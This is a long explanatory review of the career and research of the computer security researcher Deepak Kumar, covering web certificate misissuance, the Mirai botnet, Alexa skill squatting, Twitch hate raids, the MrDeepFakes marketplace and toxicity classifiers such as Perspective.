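# Deepak Kumar: career and research, from Illinois to UC San Diego

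## Education, posts and collaborators

Deepak Kumar is a computer security researcher and, since July 2024, an assistant professor of computer science at the University of California San Diego. He studies how people use the Internet to harm others. His early papers dealt with web infrastructure and household devices, and his later ones mostly with harassment and misinformation. His methods have changed less than his subjects, and he still collects large amounts of data from systems in ordinary use and looks for what goes wrong there.

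Kumar calls his field sociotechnical cybersecurity, by which he means the study of security threats that arise where people and technology meet. In a short UC San Diego profile, *Deepak Kumar*, he describes the term as one he has recently taken to using, though he began the work earlier. He did not use it in the CV he posted in March 2024, where he described his subject as security, privacy and online abuse. By October of that year, the term was central to UC San Diego's article on his arrival, *Creative and Collaborative Thinking Brings Cybersecurity Researcher Deepak Kumar to CSE* (2024). His name is common, and the computer science bibliography dblp lists his papers under *Deepak Kumar 0006*. Twelve other researchers have numbered entries there under the same name.

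### Michigan and Illinois

Kumar earned his bachelor's degree in computer science from the University of Michigan in 2016. By then he had spent one summer as an intern at Microsoft and was about to start a second. He then joined Michael Bailey's research group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, where he finished his doctorate in August 2020. He and Bailey worked on topics including faulty web certificates, the Mirai botnet and Amazon's Alexa voice assistant.

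Those studies all use Internet measurement, which means collecting data at scale from live systems, such as websites, devices or platforms, to learn how they behave in practice. A laboratory test can show that one model of camera has a weak password, but not how many such cameras are running in people's homes or in which countries.

Kumar's dissertation, *A Principled Approach to Measuring the IoT Ecosystem* (2020), applies the method to the Internet of Things, everyday objects with a network connection, such as televisions, thermostats and light bulbs. In active measurement, a researcher sends messages to machines and records which ones answer and how, which shows what a device can do. In passive measurement, the researcher only observes activity, such as the traffic on a home network, to see what the device does in practice. The results can differ widely. In a three-week study with 275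 volunteers, Kumar found that 73% of the devices in their homes offered at least one network service to anyone who probed for it, but devices used on average only 19% of the services they offered. An attacker can still use the idle services.

Where a researcher measures from also affects the results. A home router hides the devices behind it, so a scan of the public Internet finds few smart light bulbs. MQTT, a messaging protocol common in connected devices, appeared on 1.5% of the devices inside homes and on almost none of those exposed to the public Internet. Kumar's thesis is that any single technique or vantage point gives a biased picture.

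Data from inside home networks is hard to get because it takes volunteers or a company that already has software in people's homes. The dissertation's largest dataset covers 83 million devices in 16 million households and came from network scans that users of Avast's security software started themselves. In the acknowledgments, Kumar thanks his collaborators for ideas and support, and "the industry folk" especially for their data.

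### Stanford and the turn to harassment

Zakir Durumeric, who leads the Empirical Security Research Group at Stanford, sat on Kumar's dissertation committee and had co-written papers with him since Kumar's first conference paper in 2017. He is the only adviser Kumar names for his Stanford postdoc, which ran from 2020 to 2023. Durumeric co-wrote 16 of the 23 conference papers on Kumar's March 2024 CV, and Bailey co-wrote ten. Dan Boneh, a Stanford cryptographer whom Kumar lists only as a co-author, co-wrote two: a 2021 overview of online abuse and a 2023 study of AI code assistants, which are language models that write code on request.

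A Computing Innovation Fellowship paid for the postdoc. The Computing Research Association ran the programme, with support from the National Science Foundation, to help new PhDs through the pandemic job market. Schmitt (2020) reports in *CI Fellowships Help Postdoctoral Researchers Launch Academic Careers in Uncertain Economic Times* that the programme selected 59 researchers from 550 applicants. Kumar's project title, "Incorporating User Experiences to Improve Automated Detection of Toxic Content Online", listed in CRA's *CIFellows 2020 For the Record*, reflects the change of subject. For 2022–2023 he also won a Magic Grant from the Brown Institute for Media Innovation, which Stanford and Columbia run together. According to the Brown Institute's *The winners are in!*, Kumar, Durumeric and the Stanford computer scientist Michael Bernstein proposed a tool that would let journalists filter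 out harassment using models trained on examples they supplied.

By October 2021 Kumar was giving talks on hate and harassment "as a Security Problem". The reasoning is roughly that security research starts from an adversary who turns a system against its users, and a harasser fits that description. Harassment involves an attacker, a target, a technique (flooding a chat with automated accounts, say) and a platform whose features make the technique easy. Security researchers are also used to opponents who adapt to new defences. In the 2021 overview, whose abstract appears on Google Research's *Kurt Thomas* page, Thomas and thirteen co-authors, including Kumar, argued that existing security, privacy and anti-abuse protections fall short against this threat.

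The analogy is imperfect in one respect, because engineers can mostly agree on what counts as malware, but people disagree about which comments are abusive. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 participants and found this disagreement. Someone therefore has to decide whose definition of abuse a filter will use before it can block abusive comments.

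Kumar often worked with two doctoral students from Durumeric's group during these years. Hans Hanley led five papers with him on misinformation and conspiracy websites, and Catherine Han led four, on subjects including harassment on the streaming site Twitch and tools for journalists. Jeff Hancock, a professor of communication at Stanford, joined some of the work on harassment. In 2023 Kumar was programme chair and a founding organiser of SecHOPE, an IEEE workshop on security and online harassment.

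### Classifiers, thresholds and the Perspective API

Much research on online abuse relies on toxicity classifiers, programs that label text as toxic or not toxic. The best known is the Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the discussion. A website or researcher submits a comment and gets back a score between 0 and 1.

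To classify comments by their score, somebody has to choose a threshold, the value above which a comment counts as toxic. A lower threshold catches more toxic comments but also tends to flag more harmless ones. Suppose a forum has 1,000 comments, 50 of them toxic, and a low threshold flags 100 comments, 45 of them toxic. The classifier's recall, the share of toxic comments that it catches, is then 90%, and its precision, the share of flagged comments that are toxic, is 45%. If a higher threshold flags only 25 comments, 24 of them toxic, precision rises to 96% but recall falls to 48%. A moderator who checks every flag by hand might prefer the low threshold, but a system that deletes flagged comments with no human check would delete 55 harmless ones at that setting.

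Jigsaw scales Perspective's scores against a dataset that is half toxic, a very different mix from real forums. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that a score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean a comment has an 80% chance of being toxic. They reviewed 241 papers that use or study the tool, and they describe the choice of threshold as arbitrary and often unreported. Jigsaw also retrained the model without publishing a record of the changes. When another team rescored a standard set of test prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. Studies that use Perspective, including any of Kumar's that do, may therefore be counting different things even at the same threshold.

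In *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says it will end Perspective's service after 31 December 2026 because AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets of text, so researchers will still be able to study how it behaved, but nobody will be able to rerun an old study on it.

### Ties to Google

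Kumar worked at Google once, as a software engineering research intern from May to August 2018. His CV doesn't name his team, and his university profiles don't mention the internship. He has also written papers with Google researchers. By March 2024, Kurt Thomas had co-written four with him and Elie Bursztein three. Sunny Consolvo and Patrick Gage Kelley had each co-written two, both on online abuse. USENIX, a computing association, lists Thomas as a member of Google's Security and Anti-Abuse Research team. Kumar may have interned on that team, but his papers with Thomas aren't evidence of it, because the two had already published with Bursztein on Mirai in 2017, a year before the internship.

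Kumar's other ties to Google are financial. A copy of his August 2025 CV on a third-party site lists a $125,000 gift from Jigsaw for a project called "Annotating Community Moderation" and a $100,000 Google Academic Research Award. The two total $225,000, the same amount the CV lists for his Computing Innovation Fellowship. The Magic Grant was worth $107,580. Neither Google grant appears on his March 2024 CV, so both probably came after he finished his main study of AI content moderation.

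### San Diego

Kumar lists no post between the end of his Stanford fellowship in 2023 and his start at UC San Diego in July 2024. He also writes plays and musicals, and the Old Globe theatre in San Diego scheduled his *House of India* for its 2025 season.

He has also joined the university's healthcare cybersecurity centre. In his profile there, he writes that he can think of no more crucial setting to protect than hospital systems, which attackers often cripple. His work in this area still seems to be mostly planned, as none of the papers on his August 2025 CV is about hospitals.

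Kumar's group is still young. In late 2025 he was advertising for doctoral students to start in autumn 2026. Arshia Arya, a co-author on 2025 work about researchers' use of intimate images without consent, also co-wrote a 2026 Web Conference paper with Shaokang Jiang, Kristen Vaccaro, Kumar and others, according to the bibliographic site rankdblp.

The Google award supports a more unusual idea, having a chatbot talk to people who post toxic comments. It is an unrestricted grant, one of 95 in the programme's first round, for a proposal entitled "Automated Conversational Interventions to Curb Toxic Content in Online Communities" (UC San Diego, *Three Computer Scientists Earn First Ever Google Academic Research Awards*, 2024). In January 2026, Foote, Kumar and colleagues reported an experiment on this subject with 893 Reddit users in *Taming toxic talk*. The team had recruited them between August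 2023 and April 2024, before the university announced the award, so the grant appears to support continuing the work rather than this experiment.

Moderators of seven large Reddit communities let the researchers contact people whose comments they had removed for toxicity, and 12% responded. Some participants went into a control group that had no conversation. The others talked to one of five chatbots running on OpenAI's GPT models, each with its own style of persuasion, such as telling stories or appealing to group norms. About a fifth of the participants reflected on their own behaviour, and with the best approach 38% did. But about a fifth of the conversations also included some hostility.

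No chatbot produced a statistically significant drop in toxic behaviour over the following month compared with the control group. This is sobering next to the laboratory studies in which chatbots shift people's opinions. Those studies mostly pay participants and ask them what they think, whereas Foote and colleagues measured what people went on to post. They also found that users with a history of hostility were less likely to have a good conversation, so the chatbots may have worked best on people who were unlikely to post much more abuse anyway.

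## Measurements of deployed systems, from web certificates to deepfake markets

In a measurement study, Kumar and his co-authors define a type of fault or attack and count how often it appears in their data. With enough records, they can tell how common a problem is and where it is concentrated. They usually can't tell what caused it, because they changed nothing and had no comparison group, and they miss whatever happens out of public view. Intent is even harder to establish than cause, because an attacker and a careless person can leave the same record.

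In the earliest studies, researchers could often use a written standard to decide what counted as a fault. Later studies looked at people attacking other people, and the researchers had to decide for themselves what counted as an attack.

### Faulty web certificates

A web certificate is a file that a website uses to prove its identity to a browser. It ties the site's name to a cryptographic key, and the browser checks it before opening an encrypted connection. Organisations called certificate authorities issue certificates. Browsers trust hundreds of authorities, and even small ones can issue a certificate for nearly any website, so one careless authority can endanger sites that have never dealt with it.

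In *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* (2018), Kumar, Wang and colleagues turned two published standards for constructing certificates into 220 automated checks in a program called ZLint. Each check tests a single rule, for instance that the certificate uses version 3 of the standard format. If a certificate breaks a compulsory rule, ZLint records an error, and the paper counts the certificate as misissued. If a certificate departs from a recommendation, ZLint records only a warning. Each check also includes the date its rule took effect, so ZLint doesn't apply newer rules to older certificates.

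Kumar and his colleagues ran ZLint on about 240 million certificates from Censys, a search engine that gathers them from public logs and scans of the Internet. They found errors in 12.4% of the certificates issued in 2012 and 0.02% of those issued in 2017. Three large authorities had signed 80% of the 61 million certificates valid in July 2017, with almost no mistakes. The biggest of them, Let's Encrypt, had made 13 errors in 37 million certificates. That many good certificates would lower the error rate even if no other authority improved, but the number of faulty certificates also fell, from 287,454 to 23,207, so some authorities must have made fewer mistakes or issued fewer certificates.

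Small authorities did far worse. Nearly half of the organisations in the data made errors in at least 10% of their certificates, and 18 made errors in all of them. These small authorities tended to repeat a single mistake. For example, all 968 of Nestlé's certificates lacked the same policy statement.

ZLint checks only the finished certificate, so it can't detect whether the authority verified that the applicant controlled the website, which matters much more than a missing field. Kumar and colleagues therefore asked whether authorities that make small errors also tend to have serious failings. Chrome and Firefox had recently moved to stop trusting three authorities, and among the 16 organisations with more than 100,000 certificates, those with high error rates were more likely to have lost the browsers' trust (a correlation of 0.71). However, the distrusted organisations in this group belonged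 to only two companies, and the correlation fell to 0.58 when the researchers grouped organisations by owner. It disappeared across authorities of all sizes. This is weak support for using errors as a predictor, and the researchers suggest only that errors can help people decide which authorities to examine more closely.

Two bugs in ZLint wrongly gave seven authorities high error rates in *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild*, which listed D-Trust at 99.8%. The results covered millions of certificates, too many to check by hand, and the researchers learned of the bugs from D-Trust and another authority, Microsec. The researchers then published a correction, which removed one of the 18 organisations listed as having errors in every certificate.

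The team released ZLint as free software. By the time the paper came out, the two leading certificate search engines, crt.sh and Censys, had built it in, and several authorities were contributing to its code. ZLint could check 327,000 certificates an hour on one processor core, compared with 14,000 for an earlier tool. The team hoped that because ZLint was so fast, authorities would run the checks as part of issuing certificates, when they could still fix a mistake.

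### Household devices and Alexa

Kumar had already worked on insecure household devices. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017) tracked a network of hijacked cameras, routers and similar devices that peaked at about 600,000 infections. dblp lists the paper's 19 authors alphabetically.

*All Things Considered* (2019), the study of 16 million households that also went into his dissertation, found that fewer than 17% of TP-Link home routers in North America had guessable passwords, compared with nearly half in Eastern Europe and Central Asia, though scans can't show why the rates differ.

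In the Alexa study, the researchers also built an attack and tested it. Alexa runs apps from other companies, which Amazon calls skills. When a user asks for the Lyft skill, Amazon's servers turn the speech into text and pass the request to the skill with that name. Since April 2017, users haven't needed to enable a skill before using it, so if the name is transcribed incorrectly, the request can go straight to another developer's skill.

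Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018), in *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, looked for speech-recognition mistakes regular enough for an attacker to exploit. They built a skill that returned the text Alexa heard, and fed it 11,460 recordings from a linguistics project, covering 188 words and 60 speakers from six American dialect regions. They submitted each recording 50 times because Alexa didn't always hear it the same way. Alexa got the word right 68.9% of the time. These were single words without context, so the figure is a poor guide to how often Alexa misunderstands an ordinary request.

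Many of the errors vary too much to be useful to an attacker. Alexa misheard "unadvised" in 147 different ways. But it misheard 24 of the words more than half of the time, usually as the same wrong word. Some of these pairs sound alike, such as "sail" and "sale", and others differ by one sound, such as "wet" and "what". An attacker could register a skill under the wrong word and wait for Alexa to send users there. Kumar and his coauthors call this skill squatting, by analogy with typosquatting, in which someone registers a misspelt web address to catch people who mistype the real one.

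To test the attack, they used half of the speakers to find 27 predictable errors, built a pair of skills for each, and tried the pairs on the other half. Alexa opened the wrong skill at least once for 25 of the 27 pairs. The attack worked more than half of the time for 18 pairs and every time for three, including "coal" and "call". It never worked for "boil" and "Boyle", even though Alexa had transcribed "boil" as "Boyle" in 94% of recordings in the first stage. A list of transcription errors alone would therefore have overstated the danger for some words.

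Some errors were also specific to a group of speakers. Alexa confused "fade" with "feed" in 59% of attempts by speakers from the Mid-Atlantic region, compared with 15% overall. An attacker could therefore, in principle, target people from one part of the country. These rates are rough because there were only ten speakers per region.

Kumar and colleagues showed that the attack could work and reported it to Amazon. They kept their skills in a developer environment because publishing them could have affected real customers. They also searched the names in the public store and found 381 pairs that Alexa might confuse. One user of Phish Geek, which offers facts about the band Phish, complained of getting facts about fish, and the store also had a skill called Fish Geek. But two developers can choose similar names by accident, and the researchers found no clear evidence that anyone had done it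 on purpose.

Other researchers have since worked on a defence. *SkillFence* (Hooda, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) reports a system that secured 91% of the skills a user would need, with a false acceptance rate of about 20%.

### Hate raids on Twitch

Kumar later applied the same approach to what people post online. For *Understanding the Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2023), he and three colleagues followed 929,000 accounts that posted more than 14 million toxic comments over 18 months. In *Specious Sites* (2024), Hanley, Kumar and Durumeric used a language model to group similar passages from 1,334 unreliable news websites into 52,036 storylines, and tracked which sites started and spread them. If two sites run the same false story a day apart, the second may have copied the first, or both may have taken it from a source outside the study.

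On Twitch, viewers post in a public chat beside the live video. In the summer of 2021, attackers began flooding these chats with hateful messages, often from bots. Streamers called the attacks hate raids.

In *Hate Raids on Twitch* (2023), Han, Seering and colleagues recorded about 245 million chat messages from 9,664 channels over two weeks that September. To find the raids, they started from a list of 1.3 million suspected bots that streamers had compiled and shared for others to block. Of these accounts, 516 had posted in the recorded chats. The researchers confirmed that the messages were hateful, searched for other accounts posting almost the same text, and repeated the search until they found no new accounts. They identified 1,583 bots in total, and counted bot messages sent within two minutes of each other as part of the same raid.

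This identified 60 raids on 57 channels, or 0.6% of the channels in the sample. Half of the raided channels faced at least 32 bots, and in most raids all the messages arrived in under 16 seconds. Nearly all the bots had names made of random letters and numbers, and about two thirds appeared in only one channel.

The attackers' targets were harder to establish. All but one of the raids contained anti-Black racism, yet only about a tenth of the raided streamers were Black. The attackers mostly pasted the same abuse everywhere, which the researchers call "canned hate". But the choice of channels wasn't entirely random. Twitch lets streamers label their channels with tags, and 13.5% of the raided channels carried an LGBTQIA+ tag, against 2.4% of the others. For tags marking a streamer as Black or African American, the figures were 9.6% and 0.2%. The attackers may have used the tags to find victims,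 although each kind of tag appeared on fewer than ten raided channels. When the researchers judged streamers' race from their videos instead of their tags, they found no significant difference between raided channels and a random sample.

The researchers also interviewed seven streamers who were Black, LGBTQ+ or both, and they described attacks much worse than a 16-second burst. One said a raid lasted about three and a half hours of a four-and-a-half-hour stream. Another hired a lawyer after attackers threatened the streamer's children. Some attackers published home addresses and targeted streamers on other platforms.

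No raid in the recorded data lasted for hours like that. Han and colleagues left out channels that averaged fewer than 100 viewers, partly to respect the privacy of small communities, and nearly 99% of Twitch streams have fewer than 50. They could also find only bots connected in some way to the streamers' own list. They recruited several interviewees because news reports named them as heavy targets or because they were active in discussions of the raids. The chat data probably misses the worst attacks and the interviews probably overrepresent them, so neither reliably shows what the average victim experienced.

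Streamers organised their own defence. Some set up a "panic button" that locked the chat. A developer known as Sery began asking for examples of raid messages on 14 August 2021, and within about two months more than 55,000 channels had installed his blocking tool, Sery_Bot. On 1 September streamers held a one-day boycott, and activity on Twitch fell by up to 15%, according to one outside estimate. One interviewee thought the boycott had raised awareness, but another complained that the organisers had made hardly any concrete demands.

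Twitch disabled most of the bot accounts quickly and added phone verification near the end of the wave. It didn't release Shield Mode, its official version of the panic button, until November 2022. All seven streamers were disappointed with the company. Han and colleagues argue that ordinary precautions, such as limiting how fast anyone can create accounts, might have prevented many of the raids. That seems plausible given how crude the bots were, but two weeks of observation can't test it. Such precautions also wouldn't have stopped a wave in March 2022, when people carried out the raids by hand.

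### The MrDeepFakes market

MrDeepFakes was a website for sexual deepfakes, pornographic videos that use AI to show a real person's face, almost always without consent. It opened in 2018, after Reddit banned a forum on the subject. Visitors could watch videos on one part of the site and commission new ones on the other.

For *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024), Han, Li and colleagues copied the public text of MrDeepFakes in October and November 2023, including 43,350 forum posts and the descriptions of 42,986 videos. They downloaded no images or videos and didn't contact any users. By then people had watched the videos more than 1.5 billion times. The site had 1,880 uploaders, but 657 of them had posted over 95% of the material.

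Uploaders usually named the person they were depicting, so the researchers could look up the 1,942 people who appeared most often. Women made up 95.3% of them, and most of the 1,942 were actors, musicians, television personalities or social media influencers. The site's rules allowed only celebrities and set a minimum number of followers, such as 100,000 on Instagram. But 271, or 14%, fell well short, and the researchers could find no trace of 29 of them online. Two users had made more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newsreaders, most of them little known outside their jobs. The true share of private individuals may well be higher, as the researchers didn't look up people who appeared less often. But a few targets may have deleted their accounts because of the videos, which would make them look less famous than they had been.

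Buyers posted requests, and sellers replied in public or by private message. The forum held 830 paid requests from 707 buyers, over 90% of whom posted only once. Of the paid requests that got a reply, half got one within 16 hours. One seller replied to 531 requests. Sellers used their videos on the site as advertisements, and the site gave a "verified" badge to creators who could show they made their own material.

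Prices are the weakest part of the data, because buyers and sellers mostly settled them in private. The researchers found 58 posts with usable figures, and the average asking price was $87.50. The lowest offer was $1 for a one-minute video. The highest figure, $1,500, was a moderator's guess at what a special effects professional would charge for a scene too complicated for AI. The researchers also collected 292 Bitcoin addresses from video pages. A fifth of these had received at least $1,000, but the researchers couldn't tell which payments were for deepfakes.

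The forum gave better evidence of motive than the certificates or the Alexa store because many buyers explained their reasons. Two researchers independently sorted a random sample of 263 paid requests by theme. Buyers tied 24% of the requests to sexual pleasure and presented 7% as a service to the community. A few wanted to humiliate the woman, including one who hoped a video would "humble her". Han and colleagues hadn't seen the community motive in earlier accounts of online abuse. However, buyers wrote these explanations to attract a seller and may have left out other reasons.

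At least one buyer requested a video of someone they said was their partner. A verified seller took the job, and the buyer later praised the result. The moderators didn't remove the request, although it broke the site's rule against private targets.

### After the site closed

MrDeepFakes shut down on 5 May 2025, before Han and colleagues presented their paper at that year's USENIX Security conference. The site said that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn its service. A week before the closure, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent. Nobody has confirmed that the bill caused the shutdown.

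The trade moved elsewhere. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) compared deepfake sections on three other sites with those sites' ordinary pornography sections to estimate how many deepfake posts there would have been without the bill and the closure. The actual number exceeded the estimate by about 737 posts a week on one forum and about 3,294 a week on a request board on 4chan, an anonymous message site.

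This design provides a comparison that a study of a single site lacks, but it can't establish the cause. The increase on the first forum began in March, before the vote, and 4chan had been offline for eleven days in April. Better AI tools could also have increased deepfake posts without affecting ordinary pornography. Comparing the two would then wrongly attribute that growth to the bill and the closure. The study is still strong evidence that the closure didn't reduce activity on these three sites.

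Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also read 1,000 opening posts on the 4chan board and classed 86% as requests for sexual deepfakes. Most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, whom posters often described as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates. MrDeepFakes claimed to forbid requests targeting such people. This suggests that a study of MrDeepFakes alone would understate the danger to ordinary women. It doesn't prove that buyers have switched from celebrities to people they know, because the two sites always had different users and rules.

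The US government has started to use the new law against websites, seizing two deepfake domains in June 2026, according to Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026). The act gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image once someone reports it, and people who publish one face up to two years in prison.

Buyers need skilled sellers less than they did in 2023. Nudification sites now sell the process as a ready-made service, and an article published by USENIX describes sites that pay affiliates commissions of up to 50% for bringing in customers. Other people download a model trained to imitate one person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 of these models, mostly on the model-sharing site Civitai, downloaded nearly 15 million times in total. Of more than 2,000 that the researchers examined closely, 96% imitated women.

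Civitai also let users offer rewards for custom work, much as MrDeepFakes had. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) reports 289 requests for deepfakes of women and 31 for deepfakes of men. Only 24 openly asked for sexual material, but that count may not reflect how buyers used the results, since anyone who has downloaded a model can make as many images as they like on their own computer without posting them.

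## Surveys, reviews and proposals on online abuse

Counting raids and deepfake requests shows what attackers do in public, but not how many people have ever faced harassment or which comments those people would call abusive. To learn that, Kumar and his co-authors used surveys, interviews and reviews of other researchers' work. Most of these projects ended by proposing either software or a change in how companies and researchers behave.

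### Seven kinds of attack

In their 2021 overview, Thomas, Kumar and others tried to organise a scattered literature for security researchers. They drew on more than 150 papers, about everything from violent partners to coordinated mobs, and sorted the attacks into seven classes. These are toxic content (such as insults and threats), content leakage (such as publishing someone's address or private photos), overloading (flooding a person with messages), false reporting, impersonation, surveillance, and lockout and control (taking over the target's accounts or devices). One incident can fall into several classes. The hate raids on Twitch, for example, combined toxic content with overloading.

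In all seven, the attacker is trying to cause emotional harm. Most cybercriminals want money, so a defender can often stop them by making the crime unprofitable, but a harasser may continue even if it loses money. Some harassers also know their targets well. A partner who has watched the target type a password, for example, can use it to log in. Many of the security field's usual assumptions about attackers therefore don't hold for harassment, even though it looks like a security problem. That mismatch is a better reason for security researchers to study harassment than the idea that they already have the right tools.

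The overview also reports a three-year survey, in which harassment was growing and was a particular problem for young adults and LGBTQ+ people. Its most quoted figure is that hate and harassment affect 48% of Internet users, and Kumar and colleagues repeat this at the start of their own survey. The figure covers harassment of any kind, so it can't show how many people have faced the most serious attacks.

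### Who finds a comment toxic

Perspective and similar classifiers deal mainly with toxic content. A site that uses one threshold for all its users assumes they agree on what is toxic. Kumar and colleagues tested this assumption in their 2021 survey of 17,280 people in the United States.

The researchers first ran a pilot to choose which word to use in the main survey. They asked 300 people what they look for when deciding whether a comment is "hateful", "offensive" or "toxic", and chose "toxic" because people understood it most broadly.

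They then collected 549,058 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and selected 107,620 of them. Most comments in a random sample would have been harmless, so they used Perspective's scores to pick more comments from the ranges where people in another pilot had disagreed. A fifth of the selected comments scored between 0.7 and 0.8, and only a twentieth scored above 0.9.

Participants rated batches of 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". They earned $1 for a task that typically took 13 minutes. Five people rated each comment, because further ratings had barely changed the average in a pilot. That makes about 538,000 ratings, an average of 31 per participant, so many people must have done the task more than once.

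The raters disagreed on 85% of the comments, though a comment counted as disputed even if four people chose "not at all toxic" and the fifth chose "slightly toxic". The researchers had also picked comments that were likely to divide people. The widest splits, with raters at both ends of the scale, made up 7.5% of the comments. Even when all five raters agreed that a comment was toxic, they chose the same set of labels to describe it, such as "insult" or "threat", only 0.4% of the time.

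Kumar and colleagues then estimated how each personal trait affected the ratings, holding the other traits constant. LGBTQ+ participants had 1.64 times the odds of other participants of rating a comment as at least moderately toxic. If other participants had a 20% chance of calling a comment toxic (odds of 1 to 4), LGBTQ+ participants would have about a 29% chance. Religion had a larger effect, with odds 1.84 times as high for people who called it very important to them as for people who called it unimportant. Men and women barely differed in their ratings.

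People who had been targets of toxic content had 1.48 times the odds of calling a comment toxic, but people who had only seen it happen to others had 0.78 times the odds. The researchers suggest that witnesses may have become desensitised. The survey can't confirm this, partly because participants answered questions about their past experiences after rating the comments, and what they had just read may have affected what they remembered as toxic.

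### How Perspective compared

Participants considered only about half of the comments that Perspective scored at 0.9 or above to be toxic. This result depends on the researchers' threshold, which counted a comment as toxic if its median rating was "moderately toxic" or higher. If they had included "slightly toxic", Perspective's scores would have matched participants' ratings more often at the top of its range.

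The researchers examined the 100 comments whose toxicity Perspective most overrated, and 82% contained swearing that participants didn't mind. One was a compliment with a swear word, which scored 0.83. Among the 100 most underrated comments, 39% attacked people for their identity, for instance as women or members of a minority. Perspective was also easy to evade. Removing the spaces from one phrase with a swear word in the middle lowered its score from 0.93 to 0.21.

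Instagram's classifier, by contrast, missed most of the toxic comments. It warned users who were about to post something abusive, so the researchers tested it by posting 200 of the comments by hand from an account with no followers. It flagged none of the 50 harmless comments, but it caught only 41 of the 150 that participants had found most toxic.

### A threshold for each person

Kumar and colleagues proposed letting each user have a personal threshold. Suppose Perspective gives four comments scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Ana wants to hide the three with the highest scores, and Ben wants to hide only the one scored 0.9. With a shared threshold of 0.6, the filter hides the top two for both of them and makes one mistake for each. If Ana sets her threshold at 0.4 and Ben sets his at 0.8, the filter makes no mistakes.

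But changing the threshold only moves the cut-off up or down the same ranking. If the 0.7 comment is friendly swearing and the 0.5 comment is a politely worded attack on Ben's religion, he may want to hide the second and keep the first, which no threshold can do. The researchers accept that better filters would need feedback and examples from each user.

To measure the benefit, the researchers calculated the best threshold for each participant from their answers about which comments they personally wouldn't want to see. With these thresholds, the filter made the right decision 68% of the time on average, compared with 37% for the best single threshold for everyone. The paper reports this rise of 31 percentage points as an 86% improvement in accuracy.

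The 37% is a very weak baseline. For any set of comments, either hiding everything or hiding nothing must be right at least half of the time. The single threshold did worse than that because the researchers chose it to maximise the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and gives no credit for leaving harmless comments alone. Against a single threshold chosen for accuracy, 68% would be an improvement of 36% at most. (The researchers chose the personal thresholds by F1 as well, so those might also have done better with accuracy as the goal.)

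Kumar and colleagues also seem to have scored each personal threshold on the same ratings used to set it, which makes a filter look better than it would on new comments. Anyone who wanted no comments hidden got the maximum threshold, and so a perfect or nearly perfect score. Personal thresholds probably help, but the true gain is likely well below 86%.

Separate thresholds for demographic groups helped much less. Grouping people by age worked best, raising accuracy by 21%, while grouping them by politics didn't raise it at all. Platforms still have to ask people what they want to see, because demographics don't predict it well enough.

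A personal filter also changes only what its user sees. If somebody posts a woman's home address, hiding the post from her doesn't stop strangers from reading it. 70% of the time, when participants didn't want to see a comment themselves, they also thought it shouldn't be online at all. But 30% of participants saw no comment they would have removed from a platform, so removing more comments for everyone would go against many people's wishes.

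The researchers released their ratings, and Kumar later reused them to test language models.

### PressProtect

Filters are especially awkward for journalists because they need to hear from readers, including angry ones. For *PressProtect*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight Asian American and Pacific Islander journalists, seven of them women, who had experienced online harassment. All eight considered Twitter, now X, the most important platform for their work, and over half named it as a common source of harassment.

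Several journalists were reluctant to block people. Twitter told users when someone had blocked them, and one thought this would please the attackers and encourage others. Others worried about looking as though they couldn't take criticism. "I'm a journalist, and I serve the public," said one, who wanted even critics to be able to read her or his work. Two had been harassed by a colleague and feared that a visible block would hurt their careers.

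The interviewers also showed each journalist ten abusive tweets and asked what should happen to them. Seven of the eight journalists would have hidden a sexually explicit tweet. But six wanted to set at least one tweet aside to read later, either to understand their audience or to check whether a repeat attacker was becoming more dangerous.

Han and colleagues designed PressProtect, an alternative interface for Twitter, around this wish to postpone reading abuse. It sorts replies by toxicity, using Perspective with a threshold of 0.5, and by relevance to the journalist's article. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scores relevance from 1 to 5 based on the article and the reply, and PressProtect treats scores of 3 or more as relevant.

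PressProtect first shows the journalist the replies that aren't toxic, with the relevant ones at the top. A button opens the replies that are toxic but relevant, such as an insulting message that points out a real mistake. A further switch shows those that are both toxic and irrelevant. PressProtect deletes nothing, and the people who wrote the replies can't tell that the journalist is using it.

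In a test on 300 replies that two researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-3.5 found 75% of the relevant ones. When it misses a relevant reply that is also rude, PressProtect puts that reply behind the last switch, where a journalist is least likely to look, even though these are the replies that PressProtect is supposed to rescue.

Eight journalists tried PressProtect, including two from the first group. Seven saw replies to their own tweets, and the eighth saw replies to a colleague's. All thought it would help many journalists, and four thought it would be especially useful to members of marginalised groups or people covering sensitive subjects. One cared more about filtering out irrelevant replies than abusive ones. Participants expected the classifiers to make mistakes and wanted to be able to adjust them. They also wanted a way to pick out threats of physical violence, which PressProtect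 groups with other toxic replies.

These sessions lasted 20 to 45 minutes. They are good evidence that the design makes sense to journalists, but not that it would spare them distress over months of use. The original version will also stop working soon because it relies on Perspective, which is about to close.

### Treating abuse like spam

In May 2025, Kumar, Yael Grauer of Consumer Reports and Viktorya Vilk of the free-expression group PEN America proposed a similar system for everyone. Consumer Reports published their proposal as *Digital Harassment: Treating Online Abuse Like Spam*. Junk messages swamped email users in the 1990s, but within a decade all the major providers had filters that moved suspected spam to a separate folder. The technology journalist Sarah Jeong had explored the comparison between spam and online abuse in her 2015 book *The Internet of Garbage*.

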